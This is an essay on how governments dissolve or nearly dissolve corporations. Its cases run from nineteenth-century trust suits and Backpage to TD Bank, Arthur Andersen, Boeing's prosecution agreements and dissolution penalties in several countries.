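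American states inherited quo warranto. At first it was unclear how far they could use it, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1819 that a charter was a contract and that the Constitution stopped states from impairing it. The Court's *Cosmopolitan Club v. Virginia* (1908) confirmed that a court could annul a charter for misuse without breaching that rule, because the charter's owner had never acquired a right to abuse it. Delaware has since replaced quo warranto with an ordinary civil complaint for most of these cases, but keeps the old action for a corporation that disobeys certain court orders for 30 days, according to the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023).

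States used the power most ambitiously against the trusts of the late nineteenth century. In a trust, the shareholders of competing companies handed their shares to one board of trustees, which ran the companies together and could limit output and raise prices. In 1887 the owners of 17 sugar refineries formed one. North River Sugar Refining was only one of its members, though Wilkins (2026), in *If Corporations Are People, They Should Be Subject to the Death Penalty*, uses that name for the whole trust.

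New York's attorney general sued only North River. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld its dissolution in 1890 because the company had surrendered its independence to the trustees and helped to create a monopoly. The judges warned that courts should not destroy a corporation "without clear and abundant reason", since so much property and business depends on it.

The sugar monopoly survived when its owners reorganised it in 1891 as the American Sugar Refining Company, with a charter from New Jersey, which had recently begun to let one corporation own shares in others. American Sugar soon bought its main rivals in Philadelphia and controlled about 98% of the country's refining capacity. It also received the illegal rebates paid by the New York Central railroad.

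The Ohio Supreme Court did not dissolve Standard Oil of Ohio, although the case is often grouped with North River. Attorney General David Watson sued the company in 1890 and asked the court to revoke its charter because it had joined a trust that controlled most American oil refining. In 1892 the court agreed that the company had exceeded its powers, but it refused to revoke the charter because the state had missed a five-year deadline for seeking that penalty. It instead ordered the company to stop taking part in the trust agreement.

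The trustees announced that the trust would dissolve, then spent years winding it up while the same men kept control of the companies. In 1899 they moved their holdings into Standard Oil of New Jersey. The federal government broke up that company under competition law in 1911. Standard Oil of Ohio, later known as Sohio, lasted until BP took full control of it in 1987.

Nebraska had more success in one respect. In 1890 it dissolved a corporation that ran a distillery trust, as H2O notes. But a state could not reach a business once its owners moved it under another state's charter. Federal competition law, which applies across state lines, gradually replaced charter suits as the main way to attack monopolies.

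### Backpage and Delaware's shell companies

Delaware's best-known modern case concerned Backpage.com, a classified advertising website that ran many ads for prostitution, some involving children. The four companies behind it were limited liability companies (LLCs), which have a certificate of formation instead of a corporate charter. Until July 2018, Delaware's attorney general had no statutory power to seek to cancel an LLC's certificate for abuse.

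The federal government had already closed the business by then. It seized the website and its assets in April 2018 and charged its leaders, according to the CSE Institute, a centre at Villanova University's law school that works against sexual exploitation. The chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to facilitate prostitution and to money laundering, and the companies pleaded guilty too. Backpage was still in "good standing" in Delaware because it had paid its $300 annual tax, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

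In November 2018, Attorney General Matt Denn asked the Court of Chancery to cancel the four certificates. In June 2019, the companies agreed to a judgment that delayed cancellation until 31 days after the federal criminal case ends. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019) explains that federal prosecutors in Arizona had requested the delay so that the companies would still exist while courts dealt with the charges and with other people's claims. Some accounts, including H2O's, mistakenly treat the 2018 filing as the cancellation.

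James Larkin, one of the two founders, killed himself in 2023, shortly before a trial in that criminal case. A jury then convicted the other founder, Michael Lacey, of one count of money laundering, and two former executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst, of more counts. In April 2024 the judge threw out dozens of other counts for lack of evidence, including 50 against Lacey, according to Brown (2024), a Reason journalist who has criticised the prosecution. In August she sentenced Lacey to five years in prison and Spear and Brunst to ten years each. All three were still appealing in June 2025, when the free-speech group FIRE and its allies supported them in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The condition for cancelling the certificates therefore remained unmet six years after the judgment.

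Cancellation added little, because the criminal case had already left Backpage with no website, no income and no assets it could keep. Kathy Jennings, who succeeded Denn in 2019, valued the case as a precedent and soon used the power again. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations* (2019) lists companies connected to tax fraud, drug money and sanctions violations. Six belonged to Paul Manafort, a former chairman of Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and his associate Rick Gates. Two belonged to Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, who had used one to pay a woman who claimed to have had an affair with Trump.

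The state won the Manafort and Gates cases by default because nobody defended them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *DOJ secures Manafort and Gates-connected entity dissolutions* (2020). Delaware News (2020) reported that Cohen agreed to the cancellation of his companies. These cases show that Delaware will use its power, but they give little guidance on how a judge would treat a large company that contested the facts and employed thousands of people.

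Delaware also has financial reasons both to dissolve companies and to hold back from doing so. It had about 800,000 registered LLCs in 2018, which brought in $274 million a year, or 6.5% of the state's main budget, according to WHYY's *Delaware attorney general will seek to dissolve Backpage.com*. Jennings argued that removing criminal companies protected the state's reputation as a place to do business. But a contested attempt to dissolve a major employer might persuade other companies to register elsewhere.

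### The National Rifle Association

In August 2020, New York Attorney General Letitia James sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun-rights group, which had millions of members and had held a New York charter since 1871. She alleged that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, and other executives had spent tens of millions of dollars of the NRA's money on themselves and their associates, including on private flights and expensive holidays.

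The New York Not-for-Profit Corporation Law's *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution* sets grounds for dissolving nonprofits that closely resemble those for businesses, including the "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner" test. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the request for dissolution before trial. For that ruling he assumed that all of James's allegations were true, and he called them "a grim story of greed", but he found that they did not describe the kind of public harm that could justify the corporate death penalty.

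Cohen's main reason was that the executives had allegedly harmed the NRA and its members, rather than using the NRA to harm outsiders. James had not alleged that the misconduct benefited the organisation, that the NRA existed mainly to carry it out, or that it could no longer do legitimate work for its members. Dissolving it would have added to the losses of the people whose money the executives had misspent. He also thought dissolution could interfere with the members' rights to free speech and assembly, and that James could address the problem less drastically, such as by recovering the money and removing the people responsible. The New York Law Journal's *Business Divorce and Judicial Dissolution Cases of 2022* (2024) likewise suggests that the priority the law gives to the public interest decided the case.

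The rest of the case went ahead, and in February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had cost the NRA $5.4 million. He had already repaid part of that and owed about $4.4 million more. Cohen later barred him from paid work for the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor.

These results support Cohen's view that milder remedies were available. His reasoning would protect a company less if it had profited from misconduct that harmed outsiders. A business that knowingly sold a dangerous product could not claim to be the victim, and its customers would not usually be exercising a right of assembly by buying from it.

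### The Trump Organization

The case against Donald Trump's family business came closer to ending in dissolution. James sued Trump, two of his sons, other executives and several of their companies in September 2022, alleging that they had exaggerated the value of his properties to get better terms from banks and insurers. Trump denied fraud and said that the lenders had lost nothing. James relied on section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law rather than section 1101. Section 63(12) covers persistent fraud in business and allows a judge to cancel business certificates.

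Those certificates let a company trade under an assumed name, so cancelling one does not obviously end the company. On 26 September 2023 Justice Arthur Engoron ruled before trial that the defendants had committed fraud. He cancelled the certificates of the companies in the case and of any others that Trump, his two sons or two of the executives controlled. He also told the parties to suggest receivers to manage the "dissolution" of the cancelled LLCs. When Trump's lawyers asked whether the companies would have to sell their buildings, Engoron said he was not ready to decide.

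No dissolution followed. On 6 October 2023 an appeals judge suspended the cancellation but refused to halt the trial, which had begun four days earlier. In February 2024 Engoron ordered Trump and his companies to pay about $355 million plus interest, and temporarily barred Trump and the sons from running New York companies. In the same decision he withdrew the cancellation as unnecessary, because an independent monitor and a new compliance director would supervise the business. He left it to them to review any later restructuring or dissolution.

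In August 2025 a five-judge appeals court struck out the financial penalty, which had grown to more than $500 million with interest, as an excessive fine under the US Constitution. The judges disagreed about the rest: two thought James had proved her case, two wanted a new trial and one would have dismissed the suit. The two who wanted a new trial voted to leave the fraud finding in place so that the state's highest court could review it, and the bans and supervision also stood. James appealed the following month to restore the penalty. The appeals court had no cancellation left to review, so the case did not settle whether cancelling a business certificate can dissolve a company.

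### Companies chartered in another state

Whether a state can bring any of these suits depends on where the company got its charter. California's section 1801 covers only a "domestic" corporation, meaning one formed in California. American company law calls a corporation formed in any other state "foreign", even if its headquarters and most of its staff are in the state seeking to dissolve it. California therefore could not use section 1801 to dissolve a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco.

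A state can still withdraw a foreign corporation's permission to do business there, fine it and bar it from particular conduct. Losing access to a large state may hurt a company badly, but the company keeps its charter, its assets and its business elsewhere. The federal Constitution also limits a state's power to exclude a company that only sells into the state from outside.

Texas found such a ban hard to enforce against the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, a Missouri corporation linked to Standard Oil. Texas expelled it for breaking competition law, and the US Supreme Court upheld the expulsion in 1900. The company's owners dissolved it, formed another in Missouri under the same name and obtained a new Texas permit that year. Texas later learned that Standard Oil still owned most of the shares. It sued again and won more than $1.6 million in penalties and a second expulsion, which the Supreme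 Court upheld in 1909.

A company may also try to change its home state before a court can dissolve it. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021, while James's suit was pending, and announced that it would leave New York and reorganise as a Texas nonprofit. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy case that May because the NRA had filed it to gain an unfair advantage over New York's regulators and was not in financial trouble.

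## Dissolution as a sentence, and the loss of a charter or licence

Officials other than state attorneys general can also close a company. In the United States, a federal criminal court can fine a company everything it owns, and a federal regulator can cancel the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering. Courts in France and Spain can impose dissolution as a criminal sentence. In Britain, a minister can ask a court to wind up a company that nobody has prosecuted. Courts have used these powers mostly against small companies that existed mainly for crime or sharp practice, and rarely against a large business with many honest customers.

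### A fine that takes everything

The nearest thing to dissolution in ordinary federal sentencing is a fine large enough to take all of an organisation's net assets. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, provide for such a fine when an organisation operated "primarily for a criminal purpose or primarily by criminal means" (guideline 8C1.1). The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Fines for Organizations* (2022) gives a front for a fraud as an example of criminal purpose, and a hazardous-waste business with no lawful way of disposing of the waste as an example of criminal means.

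Net assets are what remains after the company has paid creditors who had no part in the crime. If a company has $10 million and owes $4 million to innocent lenders, the fine would be $6 million. The government keeps that money, whereas in an ordinary winding up it would go to the owners. But the fine cannot exceed the legal maximum for the crime, which is usually $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. A company whose net assets exceed the maximum keeps the rest. The fine also leaves the company's charter in place, although the company can do little with it if the fine takes all its assets.

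In *United States v. Najjar* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld what it called a "death penalty fine" against a car dealer that traded in stolen vehicles. The judges did not think the fine excessive, because the company had been "conceived in crime" and had done little or no legitimate business.

Few companies meet that description. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between the 1992 and 2021 fiscal years and found that 4% of them, or roughly 200, had operated for a criminal purpose (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2022). About 70% of the organisations sentenced had fewer than 50 employees. A large manufacturer that lied about one dangerous product would almost certainly fall outside the rule, however many people the product killed, because most of its business would still be lawful.

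### How a bank can lose its charter

A national bank gets its charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, and not from a state. Since 1992, a criminal conviction has been able to put that charter at risk under section 93(d), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*. The procedure depends on the crime:

- If the conviction is for money laundering itself, the Attorney General must notify the Comptroller. The Comptroller must then give notice of an intention to terminate the charter and schedule a hearing.
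- If the conviction is for certain crimes under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to guard against money laundering and report large cash transactions, the Comptroller may start the same process but does not have to.

Even a money-laundering conviction does not automatically end a bank's charter. The Comptroller must consider how far directors and senior executives knew of or took part in the crime, and whether it happened despite policies meant to prevent it. The Comptroller must also consider the bank's cooperation with investigators, any new controls, and the risk that closing the bank would leave local people without adequate banking services. The bank can challenge the decision in court. The rule does not apply to a buyer that acquires the bank in good faith, so a healthy bank could take over the branches and accounts of a convicted one.

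Regulators had never used this power by October 2024, according to American Banker's *Warren slams DOJ for side-stepping tougher action against TD* (2024). The Comptroller could have started the process in 2005, for example, when Riggs Bank in Washington pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious transactions. Riggs kept its charter until another bank, PNC, bought it a few months later.

### TD Bank's guilty plea

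TD Bank, N.A., the American retail bank of Canada's Toronto-Dominion group, was the tenth-largest bank in the United States when it pleaded guilty in October 2024. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), it admitted leaving trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored over about ten years. Customers laundered about $671 million through its accounts, sometimes with the help of five bank employees. The employees took payments for opening accounts and other services that helped move more than $39 million in criminal proceeds to Colombia. The bank also filed 564 inaccurate reports on cash transactions worth more than $412 million, omitting the name of a person it knew had carried out the transactions.

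The failures involved senior executives, who had kept spending on anti-money-laundering work flat from year to year while the bank grew, and who understood the effect. Regulators had already penalised the bank in 2013 for weak controls.

The bank agreed to a $500,000 fine and a $452 million forfeiture. Its American holding company, which owned the bank and pleaded guilty separately, agreed to pay $1.434 billion. Most of that was a fine under a rule that allows up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme. Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea* that prosecutors had never sought the maximum daily fine before. They counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, which comes to about $1.8 billion. A 20% discount for cooperation brings that close to what the holding company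 agreed to pay. With the regulators' penalties added, the total was $3.09 billion.

TD also accepted limits on its business. An independent monitor would oversee its reforms for three years, and prosecutors could extend that term. Anyone who bought a significant part of the business had to take on the bank's obligations under the agreement. The OCC capped the total assets of TD's two American banks at about $434 billion, their level in September 2024, until they fixed their controls.

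The bank kept its charter because it pleaded guilty to conspiracy under section 371 of the federal criminal code, an offence that section 93(d) does not mention. It admitted conspiring to launder money, to run an inadequate programme and to file inaccurate reports. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) explains that the holding company pleaded guilty directly to two Bank Secrecy Act offences. But a holding company is not a national bank, so it had no bank charter to lose.

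Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Justice Department in a letter of "legal gymnastics", arguing that it had structured the plea to spare the bank the full range of penalties that Congress intended (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). The plea agreement does not explain why prosecutors chose a conspiracy charge, but it records that they considered the effects on employees, investors and customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Some observers told American Banker that prosecutors avoid triggering the charter rule because they do not want to create uncertainty in the financial system.

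A hearing would probably not have ended TD's charter anyway. The executives' knowledge and the weak policies counted against the bank, but it had partly cooperated and begun to improve its controls, and closing it would have disrupted banking for millions of people. The greater danger was the notice the Comptroller would have had to issue first, because depositors who heard that the government intended to terminate their bank's charter might have withdrawn their money long before any hearing. Since the procedure can ruin a bank before anyone decides whether it should lose its charter, prosecutors have a good reason to choose a different charge, and the rule then has little force against the largest banks.

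### Countries that list dissolution as a penalty

French criminal courts can order dissolution directly. Article 131-39 of the Penal Code allows it when someone created the company to commit the crime, or when managers diverted the company from its proper purpose to commit a crime for which a person could receive at least three years in prison. The criminal court then sends the company to another court for liquidation. Political parties, trade unions and public bodies are exempt. For less extreme cases, the article provides penalties such as court supervision for up to five years and a ban on particular activities.

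In 2013 a Paris court ordered the dissolution of L'Arche de Zoé, a small charity, and fined it €100,000. In 2007 its members had tried to fly 103 children from Chad to France, describing them as orphans from Darfur, although most had living relatives.

French courts can dissolve an organisation only for crimes to which Parliament has attached that penalty. In June 2009, prosecutors asked a Paris court to dissolve two Church of Scientology organisations on trial for fraud. It later emerged that Parliament had removed dissolution as a penalty for fraud the month before, apparently by mistake, in a law meant to simplify the statute book. The court convicted both organisations that October and fined them €600,000 in total. Parliament soon restored the penalty, but could not apply it to crimes already committed.

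Article 33.7 of Spain's Penal Code lists dissolution as a penalty, and article 66 bis limits its use. Judges can dissolve a company only if it has at least three earlier convictions for similar crimes or has served as an instrument of crime, meaning that its illegal activity outweighed its legal activity. They must also consider the economic and social consequences, especially for workers.

In a leading case in 2016, Spain's Supreme Court cancelled a company's dissolution to protect its workers. The National Court had convicted three companies over more than five tonnes of cocaine hidden in machinery shipped between Venezuela and Spain, and had ordered the dissolution of one of them, the haulage company Transpinelo. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions but held that Transpinelo's more than 100 employees did not deserve to suffer for the crime. It left in place a fine of about €775 million.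 Few haulage companies could pay that much, so the ruling may have done more to preserve Transpinelo as a legal entity than to protect its employees' jobs.

Brazil's anti-corruption law of 2013, Law 12.846, treats dissolution as a civil sanction. Prosecutors or the public body concerned can ask a judge to dissolve a company that bribed officials or rigged public contracts. They must prove that people habitually used the company to promote such acts, or set it up to hide illegal interests or the identity of those who benefited. No major company appears to have been dissolved under this law. Odebrecht, the construction company at the centre of Brazil's largest corruption scandal, settled with the authorities and survived under the name Novonor. Brazil's environmental crimes law of 1998 is harsher as written, because it provides for both dissolving a company used mainly for environmental crime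 and confiscating its assets.

All three countries reserve dissolution mainly for companies whose purpose or main activity is unlawful, much as guideline 8C1.1 does. The main exception is Spain's rule on repeated convictions, which could in principle apply to a company whose business is mostly lawful.

### Winding up in the public interest

The British government has a broader power. Under section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986, the business secretary can ask a court to wind up a company if an official investigation suggests that this would be in the public interest. The court grants the request if it considers winding up "just and equitable". The government does not have to prove a crime, and the company need not be insolvent. If customers' money is at risk, the court can put a provisional liquidator in charge before the full hearing.

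The High Court used the power in 2015 against PAG Management Services, which helped owners of empty commercial buildings avoid property tax. PAG arranged for the owners to lease the buildings to new companies, which then went into liquidation because companies in liquidation did not owe the tax. The owners paid PAG a share of what they saved. The judge wound PAG up because it misused insolvency law by keeping companies in liquidation for the tax benefit instead of distributing their assets. He accepted that avoiding tax was not in itself a reason to close a business.

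An American attorney general would struggle to dissolve a company on such grounds, since state statutes generally require fraud, lawbreaking or abuse of corporate powers. English courts can also wind up a foreign company that has a sufficient connection with England, although its home country need not treat the company as dissolved. The government has mainly used section 124A against investment scams and other businesses that mislead customers. A judge must weigh the harm of closing a company against the benefit, so a large employer with a mostly sound business would have a strong defence.

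### A three-strikes law for companies

In *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2005), the American law professor and former federal prosecutor Mary Kreiner Ramirez proposed dissolving companies that repeatedly commit serious crimes, even if most of their business is lawful. She modelled her plan on laws that give long prison terms to people convicted of a third crime, and on a California bill that had failed in committee in 2003. Either Congress or a state could adopt her plan.

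A company would receive a strike for a felony conviction in areas such as fraud, bribery, environmental protection or employment. It could also agree to a strike when settling a civil case or when prosecutors agreed to drop charges in return for reforms. Each strike would last 15 years, and the company would have to disclose it to investors and advertise it in newspapers. The third strike would have to be a conviction for a serious crime.

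A trustee would then take control, with a duty to protect shareholders and creditors. The trustee could sell the business whole or in parts, passing its factories and jobs to new owners, and distribute the proceeds. If dissolution would harm the public, the trustee could instead remove the directors and senior managers and let shareholders with no ties to them choose a new board. Ramirez wanted above all to separate the company's assets from the people who had let crime flourish, and thought either method would do this.

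The most common objection concerns jobs. Debra Bowen, a California senator who voted against the 2003 bill, said there was no way to dissolve a corporation and also protect investors and jobs. Ramirez answered that a sale normally keeps a working business together, and that shareholders could sell their shares after the first or second strike. The point about a sale is reasonable for a profitable factory but less convincing for a business that depends on its reputation or a few skilled employees, because customers and staff might leave before the trustee found a buyer. Shareholders who sold after a second strike would have to accept a lower price.

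Another difficulty is that many companies might qualify. Ramirez cited research finding that 115 of the 500 largest American companies had been convicted of a major crime or paid civil penalties for serious illegal behaviour between 1970 and 1980. She accepted that dissolving or reorganising many companies at once could cause an economic crisis. Her plan would therefore ignore crimes completed before the law took effect and reserve strikes for the most serious offences.

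She also acknowledged that prosecutors could abuse the power. A company with two strikes might accept almost any settlement to avoid a third, even if it had a good defence. TD Bank's case suggests that prosecutors might also be too lenient, and choose a charge or settlement that did not count as a strike. TD had settled with banking regulators and, separately, with the securities regulator in 2013. If officials had counted both settlements as strikes, the 2024 plea could have been the third. A trustee would then have had to break up the country's tenth-largest bank or replace its managers, and would almost certainly have replaced the managers.

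## What a conviction does to a large company

Most large companies survive a conviction. TD Bank, for example, pleaded guilty in 2024 and stayed open. Yet American prosecutors have often avoided convicting large companies for fear of destroying employers, a fear that comes largely from one case, the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. A fine alone rarely puts a large company out of business. The greater danger is that a regulator takes away its licence or the government stops buying from it, and prosecutors and companies have found several ways to avoid both.

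### Arthur Andersen

Andersen audited Enron, whose hidden losses began to emerge in October 2001. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, started asking questions. Andersen managers reminded staff of the firm's policy on discarding documents, and the firm's Houston office shredded paper and deleted emails for more than two weeks. The office stopped in November, after the SEC formally demanded the records.

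Prosecutors and Andersen discussed a guilty plea. When the talks broke down, prosecutors charged the firm with a single count of obstruction of justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). The indictment became public in March 2002. The jury could not agree at first, but the judge told it to keep deliberating, and it convicted Andersen in June.

The court fined Andersen $500,000 and put it on probation for five years, a sentence a firm of its size could easily have survived. But SEC rules bar a convicted accountant from auditing publicly traded companies, and those audits were the core of Andersen's American business. Andersen agreed to give them up by the end of August.

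Andersen had employed about 85,000 people, roughly 28,000 of them in the United States, and almost all left. Most of the foreign offices joined rival firms, and many American partners took their teams and clients to competitors, so it is misleading to count all 85,000 jobs as destroyed, as people often do. But thousands of others, including secretaries and junior staff who had never worked on Enron, lost their jobs.

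In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully, but the Court held that the crime required awareness of wrongdoing. The libertarian Cato Institute blames prosecutors for trying to remove the mental element from the charge. The ruling did not establish that Andersen was innocent. Prosecutors dropped the case, but by then the firm could not be revived.

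Andersen was in serious trouble before the indictment. In 2001 it paid $110 million to settle a lawsuit over its audits of the appliance maker Sunbeam, and $7 million to the SEC over its audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management. Enron's investors were suing it too. Delta Air Lines and Merck dismissed it shortly before the indictment became public, and rival firms that had considered buying it withdrew, partly because they feared inheriting the Enron claims. Ten days after the verdict, another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud.

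Andersen might therefore have failed without a prosecution, although the indictment made its collapse much faster and more certain. Hundreds of clients left between the indictment and the verdict, so the charge itself did much of the damage. An auditor is also unusually vulnerable because investors rely on its audits only while they trust the firm. A company that sells petrol or aircraft can lose much of that trust and still keep its customers.

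*Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* applies the usual arguments about executing people to the firm and concludes that its "death penalty" was justified. But according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred and Non*, defence lawyers cited the case for years as a warning that the government should rarely charge any company, and prosecutors moved away from convictions.

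### Companies convicted after Andersen

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested that warning. Using law professor Brandon Garrett's database of federal corporate convictions, he traced what happened to the publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. He found none that had failed because of its conviction. He concluded that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies and save out-of-court agreements for extraordinary cases, since a sentence can also require a company to improve its controls.

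The main objection is that prosecutors choose defendants selectively, under guidelines that tell them to consider the harm a charge would do to innocent employees and investors. If they gave agreements to the companies most likely to collapse and convicted only the stronger ones, Markoff would have found survivors even if conviction were very dangerous. His sample also left out Andersen, a partnership with no publicly traded shares, and professional firms like it, which are the kind most at risk.

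His result still refutes the general claim that conviction puts large companies out of business, and later cases support him. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion. It stayed in business, but its New York regulator had agreed not to revoke its licence. Such cases show that a large company can survive a conviction when regulators cooperate, but they show much less about what would happen if regulators used all their powers.

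### Losing government business

A government can refuse to buy from a convicted company. For federal contracts, debarment usually works as follows:

1. An agency can suspend a company from new contracts once prosecutors indict it, without waiting for the trial.
2. If a court convicts the company of fraud, bribery or another crime that casts doubt on its honesty, an agency official can propose debarment. The company then has 30 days to respond.
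3. The official decides whether the government can trust the company now. Dismissing the managers responsible, repaying money and improving controls all count in its favour, because the rules allow debarment only to protect the government and not to punish.
4. A debarment normally lasts no more than three years and covers the whole federal government. Existing contracts can usually continue, and an agency can make an exception if it has a compelling reason.

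BP's suspension from federal contracts was fairly mild. In November 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter over the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion, and the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts, though it kept its existing ones. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014, after BP accepted five years of outside checks on its ethics and safety.

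The rules for health care are harsher. If a court convicts a company of a crime connected with Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older, disabled and poorer Americans, the health department must normally exclude it for at least five years, during which the programmes pay for nothing it supplies. Exclusion could ruin a drug manufacturer, and patients might lose medicines that nobody else makes.

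Prosecutors and drug companies have avoided that outcome by choosing which legal entity pleads guilty. Exclusion applies to the convicted company and does not automatically extend to its parent. In 2007 Pfizer faced a case over an illegal payment offered by a business it had bought. On the day it agreed the plea with prosecutors, Pfizer set up a new subsidiary, which pleaded guilty. The government excluded the subsidiary, which had never sold any drugs, and Pfizer went on supplying Medicare and Medicaid. In 2009 the same subsidiary pleaded guilty again, over illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra, and received a criminal fine of $1.195 billion.

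The arrangement protected patients and the many employees who had done nothing wrong, and the fine was substantial. But it made exclusion meaningless as a penalty. A rule that let officials choose shorter or narrower exclusions might be easier to apply to the company that actually sells the drugs.

### Deferred and non-prosecution agreements

Prosecutors can also avoid a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge in court and postpone the trial, often for three years. The company usually admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms. Prosecutors ask the judge to dismiss the charge if the company keeps its promises, but if it breaks them, prosecutors can go to trial with its admissions as evidence. A non-prosecution agreement contains similar promises, but prosecutors usually file no charge.

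Deferred prosecution agreements give prosecutors much of what they would seek at trial without the risk of an acquittal or of automatic exclusion from a government programme. The drawback is that prosecutors largely decide both the terms and whether the company has kept them. US judges have very little power to change them. British judges have more, because an agreement there takes effect only if a judge finds that it serves the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate.

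Such agreements are now less common than guilty pleas. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counts 74 corporate guilty pleas, agreements and announced decisions not to prosecute in 2025, down from 104 in 2024. Eight of the 74 were deferred prosecution agreements and six were non-prosecution agreements. According to the firm's *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026), guilty pleas made up 76% of the total, and between 73% and 77% in each year since 2022. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, counted only 34 outcomes for 2025, 21 of them guilty pleas. The totals are therefore uncertain, but most cases in both counts ended in a plea.

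Critics say that big companies get better treatment than small ones. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* complains that the department offers major companies agreements more often than it makes them plead guilty. The overall figures can't show whether the critics are right, because most of the organisations that federal courts sentence are small. But Gibson Dunn also found that all eight settlements since 2022 with at least $1 billion in criminal penalties and forfeiture involved guilty pleas. Prosecutors clearly no longer assume that a guilty plea is too dangerous for a large company, although in some of those cases the plea came from a subsidiary.

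### Boeing, 2021 to 2026

Boeing's case shows how much control prosecutors have. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. They alleged that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to the plane's flight-control software. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

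Prosecutors had not consulted the families. In 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor found that this violated the families' legal rights, but held that he could not change the agreement. The families then went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, which ruled in December of that year that their challenge was premature.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, which suggests that its managers thought it could survive a conviction, even though it earned more than a third of its revenue from the US government. O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing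 Company*. He objected to a diversity requirement for choosing an independent monitor and to the court's small role in the monitoring.

O'Connor then set a trial date, but in May 2025 prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant in place of an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge at the prosecutors' request on 6 November, though he criticised the agreement in his ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025). A judge can refuse a guilty plea because its terms are poor, but has much less power to make prosecutors continue a case they want to drop.

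The families lost again on 31 March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit decided *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. They also ruled that a video call in May 2025 had been enough consultation on the new agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave them no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. If Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, prosecutors can still refile the old charge.

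In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complains that the court rejected their challenge first as too early and then as too late. The families asked all the court's judges to reconsider, arguing that the ruling let companies exploit a mootness loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported on 26 May that the court had refused. The complaint has some merit, because Boeing's own breach removed the only agreement that a judge had found to violate the families' rights.

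### When prosecutors charge a company now

The Justice Department made leniency more predictable in 2025 and 2026. Its Criminal Division revised its policy in May 2025, and in March 2026 the Department of Justice applied a similar policy to every corporate criminal case except antitrust. The result depends largely on whether the company reports its own crime:

- A company that reports promptly, cooperates fully and fixes the problem avoids prosecution, a fine and a monitor, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Davis Polk gives pervasive or especially serious misconduct and repeat offending as examples. The company must still give up its profits from the crime.
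- If it reports in good faith but misses one of the requirements, or if aggravating circumstances rule out the first option, it can normally expect a non-prosecution agreement. Arnall Golden Gregory describes terms of less than three years, no monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the usual minimum.
- Other companies may face anything from an agreement to a conviction, with a smaller discount if they cooperate.

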